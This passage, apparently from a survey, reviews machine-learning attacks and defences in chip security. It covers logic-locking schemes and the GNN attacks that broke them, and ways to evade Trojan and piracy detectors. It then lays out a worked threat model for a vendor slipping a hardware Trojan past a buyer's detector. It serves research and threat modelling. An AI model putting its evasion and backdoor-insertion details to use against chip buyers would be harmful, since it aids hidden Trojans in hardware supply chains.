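Some logic-locking designers account for attackers who retrain their models. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey, warns against relying on ordinary synthesis to hide a key, because its rules are predictable and reversible. ALMOST therefore chooses the synthesis recipe for security, and assumes that the foundry knows the recipe and trains the OMLA attack on circuits synthesized with it.

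A recipe has ten steps, each chosen from seven operations, so there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, possible recipes. Training a new OMLA model for every recipe in the search would take too long, so Chowdhury and colleagues train one stand-in model on circuits from many recipes, and regularly add circuits from recipes that fool it. A search program then looks for a recipe that brings the stand-in's accuracy close to 50%.

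| Average OMLA accuracy over seven circuits | Standard recipe | ALMOST's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit key | 59.4% | 50.5% |
| 128-bit key | 62.2% | 51.0% |

This is better evidence for a designer than AttackGNN's result, because the foundry can retrain. The defense also adds much less overhead, changing area by about 3% at most, although one circuit became 18% slower. But OMLA started at only about 60% accuracy in these tests, far below its published figure, so ALMOST had little leakage to remove.

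Chowdhury and colleagues also considered a foundry that resynthesises the circuit to reduce its area or delay. They found no clear link between those goals and the attack's accuracy, and argued that the foundry wouldn't know which recipe to use. With Almeida and colleagues' vote, the foundry doesn't have to choose one. The reported accuracies after resynthesis also come from the stand-in model, so they don't show how accurate a model retrained on the resynthesised circuits would be.

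Darjani and colleagues instead deprive OMLA of useful training examples. They lock every XOR and XNOR gate in the original circuit, so the foundry can add its own key gates only next to other types of gate. The model therefore never learns what a locked XOR looks like in that circuit. OMLA's accuracy fell to between 46% and 58% on six circuits, even though it trained on the finished netlist. The designer had to lock 6% of the gates in one circuit and 58% in another. The foundry could also look for XOR gates in other designs, but the 66% ceiling for general training suggests this would help only partly.

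Multiplexer locks use the key to select between a true wire and a decoy, so the added gate looks the same whether the correct key bit is 0 or 1. In early versions, choosing the decoy could leave part of the circuit disconnected, which revealed the correct bit. D-MUX, from *Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* (2021), picks the wires so that both choices are plausible.

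*MuxLink* then broke D-MUX by removing the multiplexers and training a GNN on the circuit's remaining wires to predict which missing connection fits best. It recovered up to 100% of the key. Darjani and colleagues responded by locking the wires at the circuit's inputs or outputs, where the GNN has nothing to distinguish one wire from another. MuxLink's accuracy fell to 0% because it left every key bit undecided, so the foundry couldn't recover the key by flipping its answers.

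In *INSIGHT* (2024), Mankali, Sinanoglu and Patnaik report the most damaging later result. They attacked seven locks that nobody had broken, including ALMOST and *UNSAIL* (2020), which adds key gates meant to confuse a learned model. They used software that explains a GNN's predictions to find which parts of the circuit reveal the key, then improved the model accordingly. INSIGHT's average accuracy on these locks was 87.30%, compared with 49.97% for OMLA.

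Part of the gap may reflect OMLA's narrow scope, since it was built for XOR and XNOR key gates and some of the seven locks use multiplexers. But the locks had passed the usual test of keeping existing attacks near 50% accuracy, and most of the key was still recoverable. With a 64-bit key, 87% accuracy leaves about eight wrong bits and 4.4 billion keys to try, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ at 50%. INSIGHT recovered an average of 88.76% of the key bits from the two locks that are part of Synopsys TestMAX, a commercial tool.

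New locks still fail in this way. *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking* (2026) describes an attack on SCONE, a recent scheme. The attack exactly recovers the encoded inputs the lock adds, including on an Arm Cortex-M0 processor.

### Who moves last

The order of moves also matters when the tool belongs to an honest party. Someone alters a circuit and hands it over, and the tool's owner can then retrain, resynthesise or switch to another tool. Cases differ in how long the altered circuit must keep fooling the owner.

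| Tool | Who alters the circuit | Who owns the tool | How long the change has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanSAINT | Vendor | Buyer of the block | Until the buyer has built and deployed the chip |
| GNN4IP | Pirate | Owner of the original design | As long as the owner could still take action |
| OMLA | Designer | Foundry | As long as the design is worth stealing |
| GNN-RE | Designer | Pirate or competitor | As long as the design is worth stealing |

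A vendor is in the best position because it needs to get past only one check, and finding the Trojan a year later may be too late. The buyer also can't copy OMLA's way of making training data. It could insert Trojans into the purchased block, but it would have to label all the other gates clean, including those in the vendor's Trojan. A test against a fixed model is therefore fairly realistic for Trojan detection if the buyer uses a published model without retraining it.

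A pirate is at greater risk of detection than the GNN4IP results suggest. The design's owner can rewrite it in hundreds of ways, train the detector to recognise every version as a copy, and check chips the pirate has already sold.

The designer is in the weakest position because it can't change a chip's lock once the foundry has the layout. A company that relied on ALMOST in 2023 would have had to withstand INSIGHT in 2024, and the foundry can keep the layout and try later attacks on it. The AttackGNN and NetDeTox results would count as protection only if accuracy stayed near 50% when the foundry ran OMLA as published, training it on the rewritten netlist, and neither study reports that test.

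## How to justify a threat model

AttackGNN and NetDeTox both assume that the model's owner never retrains it, and they defend their assumptions mainly by calling them standard. Other papers on chip tools justify theirs by pointing to a party in the supply chain, the worst case, or a working demonstration. These reasons support different conclusions.

| Reason given | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
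|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers assume the same | NetDeTox | Results are comparable with earlier ones | Whether anyone has the assumed powers |
| A supply-chain party has the power | R-HTDetector | A particular attacker could make the change | Whether that attacker also has the assumed knowledge and queries |
| A defence should withstand the worst case | Robustness certificates | A defence that holds also holds against weaker attackers | Whether the worst-case attacker exists |
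| Somebody has built it | ATTRITION's Trojans on a simulated processor | The harm is possible | Whether an attacker would choose this method |

### Assumptions borrowed from other fields

AttackGNN calls its threat model "standard and widely-used" and cites six earlier works. NetDeTox describes a "standard black-box adversary" and cites AttackGNN and LLMPirate, but its assumption is more generous to the attacker. AttackGNN's attacker receives scores or labels, while NetDeTox's receives a numerical score for any netlist it submits. Neither paper explains why the owner of a piracy detector would give a pirate those scores.

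The backdoor papers also justify their threat models by precedent. *PoisonedGNN* follows "the standard threat model of backdoor attacks", and Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao describe theirs as consistent with related research, although it's unclear whether their attacker is the one who trains the model.

Many of these conventions come from work on images. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make models secure, says researchers like to study small changes to an input because the setting applies to many systems, attacks are easy to construct, and small changes fit intuitions about what people can see. None of these reasons concerns a particular attacker. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already found it unclear how the usual threat model applies to deployed vision systems or to other fields.

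The most detailed criticism comes from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random example and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. They ask researchers who study a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of an attacker who would have to follow those rules.

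Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may submit. Their categories fit chip tools quite well.

| Category | What the attacker may submit | Closest case in chip analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given item, with changes nobody can detect | No obvious case |
| Content-preserving change | A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate disguising a stolen design |
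| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine | A vendor whose RTL the buyer's engineers will read |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the payload | A vendor hiding a Trojan |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Someone who only wants to discredit a detector with false alarms |

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate content-preserving attacks with the example of a person who illegally streams a boxing match. The viewers don't mind a cropped picture, so the changes to the video can be large and obvious. A chip pirate's customers likewise don't mind unfamiliar gates, as long as the chip is cheap and fast enough.

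Gilmer and colleagues consider it implausible that malware writers would make only small changes to a randomly chosen malicious program. The same objection applies to attacks that start from a TrustHub circuit and keep its trigger and payload, because a vendor can design a new Trojan.

Assumptions from social networks can fail outright in hardware. Backdoor attacks on social networks use random subgraphs as triggers, which would corrupt a circuit, as *PoisonedGNN* showed with c17. The success rate of such an attack on social networks therefore does not indicate whether a vendor could use it on a circuit.

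### Supply-chain roles and worst cases

Hasegawa and colleagues justify their threat model more specifically. A designer builds a chip from blocks supplied by outside vendors, and a vendor that knows the detection method can modify its own block before delivery. This is a good argument for assuming that the attacker can change the gates, but it doesn't show that the vendor can obtain the detector's probabilities as often as it likes. The researchers need their separate argument about transparent AI to justify that second assumption.

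A supply-chain argument should also explain why the party would take the risk. Xue and colleagues assess the attacker's motivation, the attack's feasibility, the chance of detection and the overhead for each of their seven insertion scenarios. Many papers on learned detectors cover only feasibility.

Worst-case reasoning, which Kerckhoffs's principle supports, suits a paper that proposes a defence. It is less useful in a paper that proposes an attack, which is most convincing when it assumes the attacker has as little access as possible. An attack that succeeds with full access to the model shows only that the detector can fail, whereas one that succeeds without any access would threaten many more buyers.

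Gilmer and colleagues describe a useful check on worst-case tests, which they call hardness inversion. If a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, the stronger attack was probably badly tuned, because that attacker could always have copied the weaker one. The robustness test by Karn and colleagues had this problem, since the attack flipped slightly fewer predictions when it was allowed larger changes and took longer steps.

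### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether an attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. Their best-known example is a stop sign with stickers that fool a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over takes less effort, requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Gohil and colleagues use the altered stop sign to illustrate why adversarial examples are dangerous, but don't discuss this objection.

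A vendor has easier options too. It could hide the harmful behaviour in the block's firmware, which a netlist detector doesn't read, or leave in a debugging function that bypasses the chip's security. If the buyer found the function, the vendor could call it a mistake. A paper on evading Trojan detectors should explain why the vendor wouldn't use either option instead, perhaps because the buyer supplies its own firmware and reviews all debugging functions.

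*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a company's phishing detector, which had given uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

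This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses advanced ones. The sample excluded pages that the detector had confidently accepted, which are the ones a successful attacker would produce. Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Apruzzese and colleagues criticise the habit of measuring an attacker's resources only in queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their expertise. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. A Trojan designer's knowledge of circuits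 could similarly replace many queries, so a threat model for a vendor should include engineers' time.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors, against which it considers gradient attacks impractical. Outsiders can't see or query the model, and the features depend on one another, as they do in a netlist. The paper regards changes made without any feedback as the most practical attack. The closest equivalent for circuits is random rewriting, which Zhao and Shamsi found can more than halve a model's accuracy.

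*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers the criticism of gradients. An attacker can avoid computing them by trying random changes, keeping the best one and repeating. AttackGNN also works without gradients, so the criticism applies mainly to feature edits. The remaining difficulty for AttackGNN is that its search needs feedback from the detector.

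Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders can access. All six attack types they studied were possible against some systems, but the research often assumed more queries or more control over the training data than attackers have in practice. Outsiders could usually either query a model and see its outputs or not access it at all. The survey wasn't about chip companies, but this pattern fits a vendor that either has a copy of the buyer's tool or has no access to it.

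### Rare attacks that cost a great deal

Even if such attacks are rare, one hidden Trojan could affect every chip that contains the block. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) defines risk as the probability of an attack times its cost, and compares an ordinary model with a robust one that is less accurate on normal inputs.

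Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, their comparison implies that the robust model is worthwhile if

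$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

Suppose that an ordinary detector is right about 95% of blocks, that making it robust lowers its accuracy by five percentage points, and that one block in 10,000 contains a Trojan designed to evade it. The robust detector is then worthwhile if a missed Trojan costs more than about 556 times as much as an ordinary error. If an ordinary error wastes $20,000 of engineers' time, that threshold is about $11 million, which is $1.11 per chip for a product that sells ten million chips and $1,111 per chip for one that sells 10,000. If only one block in a million contains such a Trojan, the threshold rises to about $1.1 billion.

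Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models yet. They make exceptions for banks, for companies whose models become part of other companies' products, and for governments, which face hostile states. A defence contractor buying chip designs plausibly belongs with governments. If a successful attack would do serious harm, even unlikely attacks are worth considering, but that doesn't justify every assumption about the attacker. A buyer still has to compare a robust detector with cheaper precautions, such as resynthesising the block or buying from a vendor it can audit.

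### Evidence from real chips

The theft of chip designs and manufacturing secrets is well documented. In a 2018 indictment, US prosecutors valued trade secrets allegedly stolen from Micron at $8.75 billion, a figure that Gohil and colleagues describe as Micron's loss. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, and a US judge acquitted its Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, in 2024. The case concerned employees who took confidential files to a new employer, so it supports the assumption that insiders steal designs, but not that pirates rewrite netlists to evade a similarity detector.

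The evidence for Trojans is much weaker. Gohil and colleagues mention a "backdoor" in a military-grade chip, apparently the ProASIC3. Researchers reported in 2012 that this chip had an undocumented function that a secret key could unlock. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having designed any feature to bypass its customers' security and pointed to an internal test facility. Other security experts also thought the function was probably left over from debugging. Nobody has shown that it was put there to do harm.

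In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and an outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. *Bloomberg* stood by its story. Even if the story is true, a tool that reads netlists would not have detected the spy chips, because they were separate components added to a circuit board.

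Researchers have built working Trojans. Gohil and colleagues cite one designed for Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and another that uses a capacitor to gain extra privileges on a manufactured chip. The Ivy Bridge design changes the silicon's doping but not the netlist, while the capacitor is an analogue part that a foundry could add to the layout. These demonstrations support the assumption that a foundry could do serious harm, but neither they nor the alleged incidents show that a vendor could get malicious logic past GNN4TJ or TrojanSAINT.

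There is also little public evidence that chip companies rely on learned detectors. HTfinder, the commercial service that Hasegawa and colleagues mention, performs only a few inspections a year. Gohil and colleagues name Intel, Qualcomm, Synopsys and Cadence as companies that invest in hardware security, but that does not show that they use GNNs to approve purchased blocks. *PoisonedGNN* argues that researchers should find the weaknesses of these tools before companies adopt them widely, which is a justification that fits this situation better.

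### A full specification for a dishonest vendor

Suppose a vendor sells a block of 10,000 gates as a netlist and has hidden a 20-gate Trojan in it. The buyer has trained its own detector, which labels each gate. The table gives all seven parts of the threat model for this case. The numbers are examples, which a researcher would adapt to the product.

| Part | Specification | Source or reason |
|---|---|---|
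| Goal | The buyer accepts the block and ships chips in which the Trojan works | Hasegawa and colleagues' scenario, in which a designer checks outside blocks before using them |
| Allowed changes | Any gate, wire or name in the vendor's own block, including the trigger and payload | The vendor wrote the block and controls nothing else |
| Conditions | The block passes the buyer's tests and obeys the design rules, the trigger can fire, and the Trojan survives synthesis | Krieg's conditions for a practical Trojan |
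| Cost limit | At most 12 extra gates to disguise the Trojan, no added delay on the slowest path, and three months of one engineer's time | The block must meet its specification; the engineer's time is a judgement |
| Knowledge | The published method, its features and public benchmarks, but no weights, private training circuits or queries | Methods are public, while the buyer's detector is in-house |
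| Timing | One delivery, after the buyer has trained the detector | A rejected vendor may lose the customer |
| Defender's reply | The buyer resynthesises the block and may retrain the detector before checking it | The buyer has the netlist and its own training data |

The buyer has no clean copy of the block, so the specification doesn't include an equivalence check. Taking a finished chip apart could reveal changes made during manufacture, but *PoisonedGNN* points out that the damage would already be done.

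### False alarms and the success criterion

Requiring the detector to flag nothing would be too strict, because it also flags clean gates. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* gives false-alarm rates for circuits whose whole host family was absent from training, the situation closest to buying an unfamiliar block. The table applies the paper's average rates to the 10,000-gate example.

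| Classifier | Trojan gates caught | Clean gates flagged | Trojan gates flagged, of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39% | 0.31% | 8 | 31 | 20% |
| XGBoost | 55% | 0.74% | 11 | 74 | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 6.13% | 14 | 612 | 2% |

An older detector, a support vector machine, did even worse. According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), it caught 82.6% of Trojans but also flagged about half of all normal circuit elements, so roughly 95% of its alarms were false.

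The buyer therefore needs a rule for deciding which blocks an engineer should examine. One option is to look for clusters, since a Trojan's gates are usually connected. Let $n_f$ be the size of the largest connected group of gates that detector $f$ flags. The buyer sets a threshold $\tau_f$ so that no more than 5% of clean blocks from unfamiliar host families exceed it. If $r(c')$ is the vendor's block after resynthesis, the attack evades the detector reliably enough when

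$$\Pr_f\left[\,n_f(r(c')) \le \tau_f\,\right] \ge 0.9$$

The probability is over the detectors the buyer might have trained with the published method, because the vendor can't see which one the buyer has. The 90% is a judgement about how much risk a vendor with a single delivery would accept. To show at least a 90% chance of evasion with 95% confidence, a researcher could train 29 new detectors on different data and evade all of them with the same block. At up to half an hour per model, as for TrojanSAINT, this would take less than 15 hours.

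The attack succeeds only if the same block also passes the buyer's other checks. Functional tests must not set off the Trojan or reveal logic that never switches, and the synthesised block must meet its limits for area, speed and power. A solver or simulation must then show that the trigger can still fire and that the payload still causes harm.

A proper test also needs clean blocks. *Hiding in Plain Sight* calls the buyer's problem the "Seeker's Dilemma", because someone using a detector in practice doesn't know whether a circuit is infected. Suppose one block in 1,000 contains a Trojan and 5% of clean blocks exceed the threshold. The buyer's engineers would examine about 50 clean blocks for every infected one, and might dismiss the real Trojan as another false alarm. Under the criterion, the vendor fails if the engineers examine the infected block at all, so the criterion may understate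 the vendor's chances.

### Changing one line

The published success rates of AttackGNN, TrojanGYM and the gate edits in R-HTDetector don't apply under this specification, because each attack used the target detector's outputs to choose its circuits. The vendor could still run the same search methods against substitute detectors and deliver the resulting circuits. Small changes to the specification would allow other attacks.

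| Line changed | Attacks that now count | Buyer's most useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rewrites and new Trojans chosen with substitutes | Train on private circuits |
| The buyer uses a public model without retraining it | Searches that query the model, as in AttackGNN | Retrain the model |
| The vendor also supplies the feature file | Direct edits to the features, such as PGD | Generate the file from the delivered netlist |
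| The vendor also trains the model | Backdoors whose triggers survive resynthesis | Train a new model in-house |

If the vendor supplies the feature file, the result depends on how carefully the buyer checks the file. Suppose the vendor edits only the rows of the 20 Trojan gates, and the buyer compares 100 randomly chosen rows with the netlist. The buyer has an 82% chance of missing every edited row, and would have to check about 1,400 rows for a 95% chance of finding one. A buyer who has the netlist could regenerate the whole file instead, so the specification would have to explain why the buyer doesn't.

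If the vendor trains the model, the line on the defender's reply matters more, because resynthesis removes *PoisonedGNN*'s trigger and probably GRAFT's. The buyer should also set the threshold for examining a block using clean circuits that the vendor has never seen. A vendor that knew those circuits could train the model to raise false alarms on them, which would push the threshold up.
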